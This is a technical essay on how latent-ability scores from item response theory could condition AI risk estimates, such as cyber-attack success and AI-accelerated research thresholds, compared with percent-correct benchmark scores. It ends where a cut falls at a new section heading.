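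The lowest trigger they propose for extra safeguards is a completion rate above zero, with the lower end of an exact confidence interval also required to be above zero. A single success always meets this requirement, although it is meant to stop one lucky run from setting off the trigger. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50, so the number of runs largely determines whether such a model sets off the trigger.

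### Latent scores in safety decisions

Latent ability already plays a part in decisions about a different risk, that AI could greatly speed up its own development. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is, roughly, that AI compresses two years of progress in AI research into one. Anthropic looks for acceleration in general capabilities, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on safety and capabilities released with the model in April 2026. The company reasons that AI hasn't sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up at all, so the measure can rule out the danger. A speed-up only calls for further investigation, because more staff or computing power could also explain it.

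The first half of this argument has a gap, because slower growth in computing power and AI taking over more of the research could cancel each other out and leave the trend looking unchanged.

Anthropic measures general capability with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A third-party summary of the system card describes the method on a page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect it to Epoch AI's public index, so values on the two scales aren't comparable. To track changes in the pace of progress, Anthropic fits one straight line to the ECI scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that ability has been rising twice as fast since that model.

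*Overview*, another page of the same summary, gives a ratio of between 1.86 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on the breakpoint. The model's score was also quite uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic accepted that the gains were above the previous trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It decided, with moderately less confidence than before, that the model had not reached the threshold. That decision therefore depended on the cause of the acceleration, which a capability score can't identify.

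Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier leading models, and a later release, Claude Opus 4.7, about 1.0 point above it. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the frontier is advancing.

### A limit of five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies adopt the same limit, under which a model should not cause AI progress to run at five times the trend or more for at least three months. The figure comes from OpenAI's threshold, which is a fivefold speed-up for "several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's, which is a doubling for a year, both put a company 12 months ahead of the trend, because the first produces 15 months of progress in three months and the second produces 24 months of progress in 12.

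To check the limit, they calculate a company's recent rate of progress from two of its leading models, released at least three months apart:

rate = (new score − old score) / time between releases

They then divide this by a baseline rate from a fixed earlier period. They read Anthropic's internal scores for Mythos Preview off a chart in the system card, so those figures are slightly imprecise.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
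|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The second row gives the official result, 2.66, because the interval in the last row is shorter than the rule allows. To reach the limit, Mythos Preview would have had to score 30 points higher than Opus 4.5, instead of 16. Measurement error is unlikely to change the conclusion that the ratio is below the limit. If each of the four scores had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.5.

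The ratio also depends somewhat on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's trend line before Mythos Preview rises by 13.6 points a year, which would give a ratio of 3.2. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, describes the rise to Mythos Preview as half a year's normal progress in two months. The nine points gained since Opus 4.6 would take 6.6 months at the baseline rate in the table and 7.9 months at the trend line's rate.

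A ratio of rates suits a latent scale in one way, because the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit cancel out. Percent correct on a single benchmark would work badly, since it flattens near the top even if progress is speeding up. But the ratio assumes that a point near 155 represents as much progress as a point near 130. The earlier comparison of the S-curve with a straight line gives little support for that assumption.

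Both Anthropic's slope ratio and the proposed limit depend only on how fast ability changes. A company could therefore progress at four times the baseline rate for a year without crossing the limit, gaining about 65 points, which is four times the distance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. Neither the ratio nor the limit links any level of ability to a number of attacks, a probability of success or an amount of damage. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to model the harm from automated AI research, because nothing like it has happened before.

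## How would a harm estimate be conditioned on latent ability?

Linking harm to latent ability (θ) requires a curve that gives the value of a harm parameter, such as the probability that an attack succeeds, at each level of θ. This curve can improve on one drawn against percent correct only if θ contains information that percent correct leaves out.

### When percent correct is enough

Under the Rasch model, the probability of a language model's whole row of answers is

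P(row) = e^(θS − Σxb) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b))

Here S is the number of correct answers, and the sum and the product run over the items. The answers and θ appear together only in the term θS. Which items the language model solved affects only Σxb, which doesn't involve θ. So once we know S, the pattern of answers contains no further information about ability. Statisticians call S a sufficient statistic for θ.

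If a language model solved exactly one of two items, with difficulties of −1 and 1, the chance that it solved the easier one is 88% whether its ability is 0 or 2. Knowing which item it solved therefore can't help us choose between those abilities.

Under the Rasch model, if every language model takes the same full test, θ is a rescaling of percent correct, so the two scores rank the language models identically. *Models* also proves a converse. If the chance of success depends on θ − b through some rising curve, and the number correct is sufficient for θ, then the curve must be logistic, which gives the Rasch model. Reporting only percentages on a leaderboard therefore loses information about ability unless the Rasch model holds.

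The two-parameter model has a different sufficient statistic. Its log-likelihood is

ln L = θΣax − Σabx − Σ ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

and the answers meet θ only in the first term. What matters is Σax, the number correct with each item weighted by its discrimination, so two language models with the same percentage can have different abilities. Suppose a test has 50 steep items with a = 1.5 and 50 shallow ones with a = 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One language model solves 30 steep items and 20 shallow ones, and another solves 20 steep and 30 shallow. Both score 50%, but their weighted scores are 55 and 45, and their estimated abilities are about 0.16 and −0.16.

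That gap is small, since each estimate has a standard error of 0.18. A much bigger gap would suggest that the two-parameter model doesn't fit. For example, a language model that solved 40 steep items and 10 shallow ones would get an ability of 0.5, but a language model of that ability should solve about 28 of the shallow items. If the two-parameter model does fit and the test is long, weighting the items will rarely change a harm estimate much.

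Conditioning on ability (θ) instead of percent correct helps more when language models take different items. With a = 1, a model that solves 60% of a set of items with a difficulty of 2 has an ability of 2.4, while a model that solves 90% of a set with a difficulty of −1 has an ability of 1.2. Any harm estimate that rises with percent correct would be higher for the weaker model. Ability estimates also don't bunch up as percent-correct scores do near 100%, and their standard errors show how little can be learned about harder tasks from an easy test. An analyst can get these last two benefits without item response theory, though, by taking the logit of percent correct and calculating its standard error.

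### The hardest task solved as an extreme case

SaferAI's risk indicator, the hardest task that a language model can solve, corresponds to an item response model with infinitely steep curves. As the discrimination a grows, an item's curve approaches a vertical step. In the limit, a language model always solves the items below its ability and never solves those above it. If the items are ordered from easiest to hardest, every row of the response matrix is then a run of successes followed by a run of failures, which psychometricians call a Guttman scale. The number correct and the hardest task solved then contain the same information, and both place θ between two neighbouring items.

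Murray and colleagues make this assumption when they select benchmarks, requiring that success on a difficult task implies success on all easier ones. They tell their experts that a language model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and that it will mostly fail at anything harder. For a model to have a 90% chance of solving one task and at most a 50% chance of solving the next, the gap in difficulty multiplied by the discrimination must be at least 2.2. If a benchmark had 40 tasks spread evenly over 8 logits, neighbouring tasks would be about 0.2 logits apart, and each would need a discrimination of about 11. The five tasks per benchmark that the experts considered are further apart, so they need less discrimination.

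With realistic curves, the hardest task solved depends a lot on luck. If those 40 tasks all had a discrimination of 1, a language model in the middle of the range would have a 41% chance of solving at least one task more than 2 logits above its ability. Adding more hard tasks would raise that chance without making the language model more able. An estimate of θ uses all the answers, including failures on easy tasks, so one lucky success changes it very little.

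SaferAI's two papers also use "hardest" slightly differently. The experts imagine a model that succeeds nine times out of ten, but the indicator in Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models is the hardest task an agent completes when it gets one attempt at each task. If a = 1, a task that a language model solves half the time is 2.2 logits harder than one it solves nine times out of ten. Using one lucky success with a curve built from answers about reliable success would therefore overstate the model's ability, possibly by several logits.

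### Building the conditional model

A version based on θ could work as follows:

1. Choose items that resemble the steps of the attack, and calibrate them on a group of language models.
2. Score the new language model on those items, and keep the whole distribution of its ability as well as the best estimate.
3. Describe several levels of ability to experts, using the items that a language model at each level would solve about half the time.
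4. Ask the experts for the probability of a successful attack at each level, and fit a curve to their answers:

   logit(p) = γ₀ + γ₁θ

5. Draw many values of θ from the language model's distribution, calculate p for each, and average the results.

The descriptions matter because no cybersecurity expert can say what an attacker could do with a model "at θ = 3". An expert can say more about a model that behaves as this table describes. Every task in the table has a discrimination of 1.

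| Task difficulty | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Chance of success at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% |

The expected benchmark scores that Epoch AI publishes for each value of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could serve the same purpose.

A 50% success rate is harder to think about than reliable success because its value depends on the attacker. An attacker who can make three independent attempts, and can tell which one worked, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who will be caught after the first failure has only a 50% chance. The question to the experts must therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether failures have serious consequences.

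The formula in step 4 is the two-parameter model, with a successful attack as one more item whose discrimination is γ₁ and whose difficulty is −γ₀/γ₁. These parameters come from expert judgment instead of the response matrix. Murray and colleagues plan to interpolate between their experts' answers and extrapolate beyond them, and this formula is one way to do that. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, an analyst could fit ln(N) instead of logit(p).

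The curve needs a floor, and a simple choice is the probability of success without AI. As θ falls, the formula takes the probability of success towards zero, but attackers who get no help from a weak language model can still attack without it. Expert estimates can have the same error. One of SaferAI's experts gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the value without AI.

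An attack with several steps needs a curve for each step, and each simulated attack should use a single value of θ for all its steps. Suppose θ is equally likely to be low or high, and an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success if θ is low and an 80% chance if it is high. The whole attack succeeds 6% of the time if θ is low and 41% of the time if it is high, for an average of 24%. Averaging over θ at each step first would give 65% per step, and only 18% for the whole attack.

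Conditioning on latent ability partly addresses a problem with existing risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that most of them treat parameters as independent, although a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating each correlation separately is impractical, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. A shared θ links all the steps with no extra parameters, but it can't represent a language model that is unusually good at only one step.

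### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and experts estimate that an attack succeeds 5% of the time with the help of a language model at θ = 0 and 20% of the time with one at θ = 3. The logits are −2.944 and −1.386, so γ₀ = −2.944 and γ₁ = 1.558/3 = 0.519. If a successful attack is treated as a test item, its discrimination is about 0.5 and its difficulty is 5.7.

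A new language model solves 99 of the 100 items. Its ability is ln(99/1) = 4.595, with a standard error of 1.0. The harm curve gives

logit(p) = −2.944 + 0.519 × 4.595 = −0.56

which is a probability of 36%. A 90% range for θ runs from 2.9 to 6.2, and the matching range for the probability is 20% to 57%. Averaging over the distribution of θ, as in step 5, gives 37%.

Suppose the analyst uses percent correct and draws a straight line through the same two expert answers. A language model at θ = 0 solves 50% of these items and one at θ = 3 solves 95.3%, so the line gives a harm estimate of 5% at a score of 50% and 20% at a score of 95.3%. At a score of 99%, it gives 21%.

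| Percent correct | θ | Attack succeeds (curve in θ) | Attack succeeds (line in percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 8% | 13% |
| 88% | 2.0 | 13% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 36% | 21% |

Between the experts' two points, the line gives the higher estimates. Beyond them it can rise very little, reaching only 22% at a perfect score. An analyst who uses the line therefore assumes, in effect, that no future language model, however capable, can raise the probability of success above 22%.

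The 36% in this example does not depend on item response theory. All the items are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, so θ is the logit of percent correct, and an analyst could get the same answer by taking the logit of 99% and fitting the same curve. On a fixed test with items of mixed difficulty, θ and the logit of percent correct would differ, but under the Rasch model each would still determine the other.

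The range of 20% to 57% also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when a language model has missed only one item. An exact 90% interval for the underlying success rate runs from 95.3% to 99.95%, which puts θ between 3.0 and 7.6 and the probability of a successful attack between 20% and 73%. The lower end hardly changes, but the upper end rises by 16 percentage points. This difference matters because, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, setting or enforcing risk thresholds may require upper-bound estimates.

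A prior on ability can matter even more. With the standard normal prior that many researchers use for scoring, the estimate of θ falls from 4.6 to 3.1, and the probability of a successful attack falls from 36% to 21%. This matches the straight line only by coincidence. The estimates fall because the prior treats the new language model as a typical member of the calibration group, but the language models that worry risk analysts most are not typical. A wider prior, or one centred on the abilities of recent models, would reduce the problem, and harder items would nearly remove it.

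Harder items would also help the analyst describe ability levels to the experts. A language model at θ = 3 has a better than even chance on each item in this test, so the analyst could describe that level only as "solves 95% of these tasks", which gives the experts little information about what the model can do beyond them.

### Which curve does harm follow?

An analyst can't use the test data to decide between 36% and 21%, because the response matrix contains no data on attacks. Even an analyst who is sure of θ has to assume a shape for the harm curve.

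Suppose the experts believe that a quarter of targets have weak defences and that the rest will stop any attack, however capable the language model. The curve then needs a ceiling of 25%:

p = 0.25 / (1 + e^(−(γ₀ + γ₁θ)))

If this curve passes through the same two expert answers, it gives 24% at θ = 4.6. Two analysts can therefore disagree by 12 points even if they agree on the ability estimate and the experts' answers. Asking the experts a third question, about θ = 5, would help to settle the disagreement, because the curve without a ceiling gives 41% there and the one with a ceiling gives 24%. The experts should always consider at least one level above the language model's estimated ability, so that the analyst isn't extrapolating.

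Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes the same point about its own index. The ECI is linear by design, but other quantities need not be linear in it. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 10 points would have matched a quadrupling. If harm depends on the length of the tasks attackers can delegate, it could grow exponentially with the ECI, but it would grow linearly if each doubling of task length added the same amount of harm.

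Psychometricians usually have to assume that a gap in θ means the same thing everywhere on the scale, but evaluators can test this with language models. *Models* describes a procedure in which the evaluator estimates each probability P by giving the language model the same item many times, then looks for a single rising curve F, of any shape, such that P = F(θ − b) for every language model and item. If such a curve fits, a gap in ability has a common unit across items. If the items need their own slopes, θ may only rank the language models.

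Passing that test would make θ a better-behaved scale, but it wouldn't show that equal steps in θ add equal amounts of harm. *General capability* notes a similar limit on Elo ratings, which rank players or language models by who beats whom. A gap in Elo has a clear meaning only as a chance of winning, and a gap in θ likewise has one only as the odds of solving items.

It seems best to calculate the estimate under several plausible curves and report all the results. Jackson and colleagues recommend such ensembles for risk models in general, and argue that differences between the results show which assumptions matter most. In other fields, researchers weight each member of an ensemble by how well it has predicted outcomes, but risk analysts can't do that until they have observed outcomes to check the predictions against.

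### Learning from a few outcomes

Suppose some outcomes do arrive, for instance from a controlled exercise in which people attack test networks with a language model's help. Bayes' rule combines them with the experts' views:

posterior(γ₀, γ₁) ∝ prior(γ₀, γ₁) × product over attempts of p^y × (1 − p)^(1 − y)

Here y is 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and p is the value of the harm curve at the ability of the language model involved. The prior comes from the experts, and its spread should reflect how much they disagree.

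In an invented example, experts can't decide whether attacks succeed 20% or 40% of the time at θ = 3, or whether γ₁ is 0.3 or 0.8, so each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%. Attackers then make 20 attempts with a language model at θ = 3, and 8 succeed. The last two columns show what happens if the next 20 attempts use a language model at θ = 3.5 and 9 succeed, or a language model at θ = 0 and 1 succeeds.

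| Success at θ = 3 | γ₁ | Prior | After 8 of 20 at θ = 3 | Then 9 of 20 at θ = 3.5 | Or 1 of 20 at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 7% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 25% | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 25% | 45% | 47% | 76% |

The first 20 attempts nearly determine the risk at θ = 3, but they leave both values of the slope γ₁ equally likely, because both predict the same success rate there. Another 20 attempts at θ = 3.5 barely change this, leaving the steeper slope with a probability of 48%. If those 20 attempts are made at θ = 0 instead, its probability rises to 83%.

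The slope matters because analysts want to predict outcomes for the next language model. The two curves that pass through 40% at θ = 3 give 55% and 77% at θ = 5. Estimating γ₁ from outcomes at θ = 3 and 3.5 would give a standard error of about 1.3, compared with about 0.4 from outcomes at θ = 0 and 3. This is the same problem as estimating an item's discrimination from too few test-takers, which came up earlier with the safety benchmarks.

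Real outcomes are likely to come from language models that are close together in ability, because attackers tend to use the best one they can get. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have ECI values of 162.5 and 161.7, each with a 90% interval about 6 points wide. Comparing attacks that used one with attacks that used the other would provide almost no information about γ₁. Ignoring the uncertainty in θ would also make the estimated slope too shallow, by about half if the errors in the ability estimates vary as much as the true abilities do.

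Analysts could compare attacks from different years to cover a wider range of ability, but defences change over the same period. Murray and colleagues warn that language models and the statistics on attacks are both changing, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other. They advise anyone attempting this to track both the best open-weight model and the best closed one, since attackers can use the two in different ways. Controlled exercises avoid much of this difficulty because the organisers can give some participants an old language model and others a new one while keeping the defences the same. SaferAI's researchers hope to register predictions before such studies and check them afterwards.

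Incident reports also seldom include failed attempts, and the number of successes depends on both harm parameters. Eight successful attacks could mean 20 attempts with a 40% success rate or 160 attempts with a 5% rate. Jackson and colleagues add that vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI was involved. As AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, it will also get harder to observe what attackers achieve without it.

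Even the cleanest outcome data give imprecise estimates when samples are small. According to Anterola and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs, which gives an exact interval of about 3% to 56% for its success rate, nearly 4 logits wide. The success rate in that simulation also keeps rising with the number of tokens allowed per run, so a harm curve should combine outcomes from different token budgets only if it includes the budget as a variable.

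### When the scale changes

The coefficients γ₀ and γ₁ apply only to the ability scale the analyst used to fit them. Suppose a testing organisation recalibrates its items with newer language models, whose abilities have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the old scale, and sets their mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1 on the new scale. The language model from the worked example moves from 4.6 to 1.7. Its answers haven't changed, but applying the old coefficients to its new score lowers the estimated probability of a successful attack from 36% to 11%.

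If the scale has only shifted and stretched, the repair is simple. When the new ability is θ* = (θ − m)/s, the matching coefficients are

γ₁* = s × γ₁,  γ₀* = γ₀ + m × γ₁

In the example, γ₁ becomes 0.78 and γ₀ becomes −1.91, and the estimate returns to 36%.

Some published coefficients already depend on the version of the ECI used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) asks whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, and puts the threshold at roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point. Even a fourfold boost to productivity, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate, would give only 9% per point. If a revision stretched the scale so that the same progress counted for 20% more points, the 9% would become about 7% and the threshold about 13%. The boost would still fall short of the threshold, as long as both numbers came from the same version. The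 *FAQ*'s figure of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon is also for the index as it stood at launch.

A refit usually does more than shift and stretch the scale. Epoch AI periodically adds results, and corrections to the data can move some language models more than others. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and 40% of those in the fourth. The index now rescales the old scores to allow for this, and drops them for any language model that also has a score on the corrected version. Such a change can raise one language model's ability estimate and lower another's, in which case no values of m and s will convert the old scale into the new one. This can happen even if the two anchor models stay at 130 and 150, as Epoch AI roughly plans. Epoch AI also said on an earlier page that it might revisit these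 anchors.

Domain scales have their own versions to track. Epoch AI calculates its cyber index from a separate refit that uses an older statistical method than the current general index does. A general ECI value can't be used in a harm curve fitted to cyber scores, although the two numbers look alike.

One remedy is to use a fixed copy of the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, did this with the April 2026 ECI data. One of its thresholds was a gap of 12 ECI points. To repeat the analysis on other scales, the researchers set the threshold at the same percentile of their sample, which was 94.7 points on a scale based on people's votes and 5.0 on another capability index. Matching percentiles works for a comparison within one sample but wouldn't work for a harm estimate, because the ability at a given percentile rises as newer language models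 enter the sample.

For harm estimates, the analyst can keep the calibrated items and their parameters fixed and score each new language model on them. This preserves the scale until the items become too easy or leak into training data, at which point the analyst needs a new calibration. The experts gave their probabilities for a language model that solves certain tasks about half the time, without seeing a value of θ, so those probabilities can be reused if the analyst stored them with the tasks. The new calibration supplies new difficulties for the same tasks, and refitting γ₀ and γ₁ takes minutes. An analyst who kept only the two coefficients has to ask the experts for their probabilities again.

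## Does latent ability predict outside outcomes better than percent correct?

A harm curve based on latent ability (θ) is worth the extra work only if θ predicts outcomes outside the test better than a simpler score does. A fair comparison must use the same language models for all three scores (θ, percent correct and the logit of percent correct) and an outcome that was not used to fit θ. The logit should be included because it can sometimes give the same harm estimate as θ without item response theory, as in the worked example.

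The comparison also requires measures that rank the models differently. The ranking by θ can differ from the other two only when items differ in discrimination or models take different items.

### Time horizons

Ho and colleagues compared their index, the first version of the ECI, with METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. They used a random 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line from capability, C, to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked the line on the other 40%. The result was

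time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

in minutes, which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The table shows R², the share of the variation in log time horizon that each predictor accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Index fitted to 38 benchmarks | 0.85 |
| Logit of GPQA Diamond score | 0.75 |
| Logit of FrontierMath score (about ten models) | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |

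The other 20 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data. Six of the 18 did better than the index, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that it predicted worse than assigning every model the average horizon. This is odd because it tests software engineering, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks too.

This comparison is between an ability estimate from many benchmarks and an ability estimate from one, since the logit of a single benchmark's score is roughly what Ho and colleagues' method would produce from that benchmark alone. It therefore doesn't test percent correct, and the result supports pooling benchmarks more than it supports θ. The natural alternative to test would be a plain average over the same 38 benchmarks. But only about a fifth of the scores exist, so each model's average would cover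 a different set of benchmarks, which is a good practical reason to use an index whatever its R².

Even the case for pooling is uncertain, because it was checked on only about ten models, the 40% held out from the roughly 26 that had both an index value and a time horizon. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, an R² of 0.85 from ten models is consistent with true values from about 0.5 to 0.96. If the true values were 0.85 for the index and 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, and the two predictors correlated at 0.95, it would take roughly 45 held-out models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

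Growth over time also inflates every R² in the table. Suppose capability and log time horizon both rise steadily with release date, and each model deviates randomly from both trends, with a spread 30% as large as the trend's. Suppose also that a model that is unusually capable for its date is no more likely than others to have an unusually long horizon. The expected correlation is still 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92, for an R² of 0.84. Release date alone might predict nearly as well as the index, so it should be one of the predictors compared with the index. Risk analysts care most about models that depart from the trend, so the useful test for analysts is whether a model above the trend on one measure is also above it on the other.

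### The same skill, scored two ways

Hofmann and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved at successive stages of training. They ran 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six openly available models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, on the same six benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters from 102 other models, none of them closely related to these six.

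The researchers measured validity by how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU for knowledge and reasoning, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande for common sense. The rank on the second benchmark always came from percent correct, which if anything favours percent correct as the predictor. The logit is not listed separately because it leaves ranks unchanged.

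They also measured how much a score fluctuates during training by adding up the sizes of all its changes between checkpoints, up or down, and dividing by the net change from first to last. A score that only rises gets a value of about 1, and one that moves 100 points in total to gain 20 gets about 5. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Items per benchmark | Rank distance: percent correct | Rank distance: θ | Rank distance: θ, adaptive items | Fluctuation: percent correct | Fluctuation: θ | Fluctuation: θ, adaptive items |
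|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The non-adaptive columns use random items, so comparing them isolates the effect of scoring by θ. Scoring by θ reduced the rank distance by 27% to 37% with 10 to 100 items, but by only 8% with 500. It reduced fluctuation less, and at 500 items it slightly increased it. With 50 or more items, most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items adaptively.

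Training progress is another outside outcome, since more training should usually mean more ability. With 500 random items, the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score was 0.79 for percent correct and 0.85 for θ.

These averages combine very different results for different models. With 100 items, the rank distance fell from 23.1 with percent correct to 8.3 with θ for Pythia-2.8B, and from 28.1 to 15.3 for Pythia-6.9B. Those two models account for about three quarters of the average gain. For K2-65B, the largest model, the distance was 5.1 with percent correct and 5.2 with θ, and θ fluctuated almost twice as much. One model isn't enough to show whether θ helps with large models in general, but the result matters because harm estimates usually concern large, capable models.

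Even on the full benchmarks, percent correct did slightly worse than θ from 500 adaptive items, with a rank distance of 9.1 compared with 8.3. Its fluctuation was 23.8, more than twice the value for 500 random items, which is strange because more items should mean less noise. The likely cause is the fluctuation measure, which becomes very large when a model's last score is close to its first.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried fitting one θ across all six benchmarks, and validity fell substantially. One of the models, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful as its training proceeded, and its percent correct on TruthfulQA fell. But its shared θ rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. In this case, percent correct on the relevant benchmark was a better measure of the model's truthfulness than the shared θ.

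The method also assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no calibration model solved, so until someone recalibrates, θ can't distinguish new models by how many of those items they solve.

### Larger models, harder questions and more attempts

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the compute used to train it. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's work on observational scaling laws connected these laws with an aggregate measure of capability. *Item Response Scaling Laws*, by Truong and colleagues, models θ as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute, then uses the item curves to convert θ into a predicted score.

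Truong and colleagues tested this on a choice that developers often face. Developers train small models on several mixtures of data to guess which mixture will produce the best large model. The study covered 25 mixtures and 14 model sizes, up to one billion parameters. Truong and colleagues calibrated the items on five mixtures. For the other 20, they estimated θ from 50 questions per benchmark and predicted which mixture in each pair would score higher at the largest size.

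The ordinary method predicts the benchmark score directly, using either percent correct or the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. Against it, θ had mixed results:

- On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, θ fitted to option probabilities tied with the ordinary method using option probabilities.
- On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, θ fitted to option probabilities did best.
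- On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no usable trend.

On the three benchmarks where the two methods tied, both beat θ fitted to right-or-wrong answers. The improvement came from the option probabilities, which an analyst can average without estimating ability. Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to items that are too similar. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. Yet Hofmann and colleagues found clear gains from θ on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, among other benchmarks, using different and mostly larger models. Whether θ helps seems to depend as much on the models and what is being predicted as on the benchmark.

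Another experiment by Truong and colleagues is more directly relevant to harm, because analysts often have to predict performance on tasks harder than the test. They split each benchmark into easy and hard questions, estimated θ from the easy ones alone and used it to predict scores on the hard ones. The errors were consistently low, including when they used ARC Easy to predict ARC Challenge. But the predictions relied on difficulties for the hard questions that had already been calibrated on other models' answers. A simple regression of hard scores on easy scores could have been fitted to those same models, and the paper doesn't report how its predictions would compare.

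θ has a clearer advantage when a model can try many times, as some attackers can. If a model solves a question with probability P on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − P)^k

Suppose a language model has a 1% chance, P, of answering a question correctly on each attempt. If an evaluator makes 50 attempts, there is a 61% chance that all of them fail. A prediction based on the observed success rate of zero would then be that every further attempt fails, although the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99%. An item response model avoids this error by combining the question's difficulty with the language model's results on other questions.

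With 50 attempts per question, predictions from θ had lower errors than predictions from raw success rates for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark. Truong and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from 12 models and 120 questions, and they removed questions with extremely low success rates, where persistence matters most.

### Cyber ranges and cyber time horizons

Other benchmarks provide what psychometricians call convergent evidence, which shows that a score agrees with other measures of a similar skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that consequential safety claims also require predictive evidence, which shows that a score forecasts a later outcome. They say that safety evaluation has hardly begun to collect this evidence, and acknowledge that their own short tests provide none about safety in deployment.

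Simulated attacks are closer to real harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use as an indicator. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the same 6 in 10 success rate on it for Claude Mythos Preview, but 3 in 10 instead of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

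Epoch AI's cyber index puts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same order, but the two rankings are not fully independent. According to Epoch AI, the index's inputs include results from the ranges and from four tiers of AISI's hacking challenges. Epoch AI couldn't include Mythos Preview's average progress on Cooling Tower because AISI didn't publish it. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower three times and no other model completed it, so the index's ranking agrees with a result it didn't use. This is a small success for the index. If the two models were equally able and made ten attempts each, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

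AISI also calculates cyber time horizons from a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend, and both are also above trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Shared growth over time can't explain this agreement, but it covers only two models, and the index again draws on AISI's own challenges. Anthropic's internal general index also put Mythos Preview above its trend, so we can't tell from these results whether a cyber scale predicts such outcomes better than a general one.

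The tasks were also too easy to show which model was further ahead. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. θ is estimated from the same answers, so it can't show which model is further ahead either.

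The ranges have no active defences, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI says its results don't show how these capabilities would translate to defended, real-world systems.

An uplift trial would include human attackers, but a trial with 300 participants and only three language models would still test θ at just three points on the ability scale. If the newer models score higher and their users also do better, then θ, percent correct and release date will all seem to predict uplift. To separate them, the organisers would need many models, including some with similar percent correct but different θ.

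### Paid work

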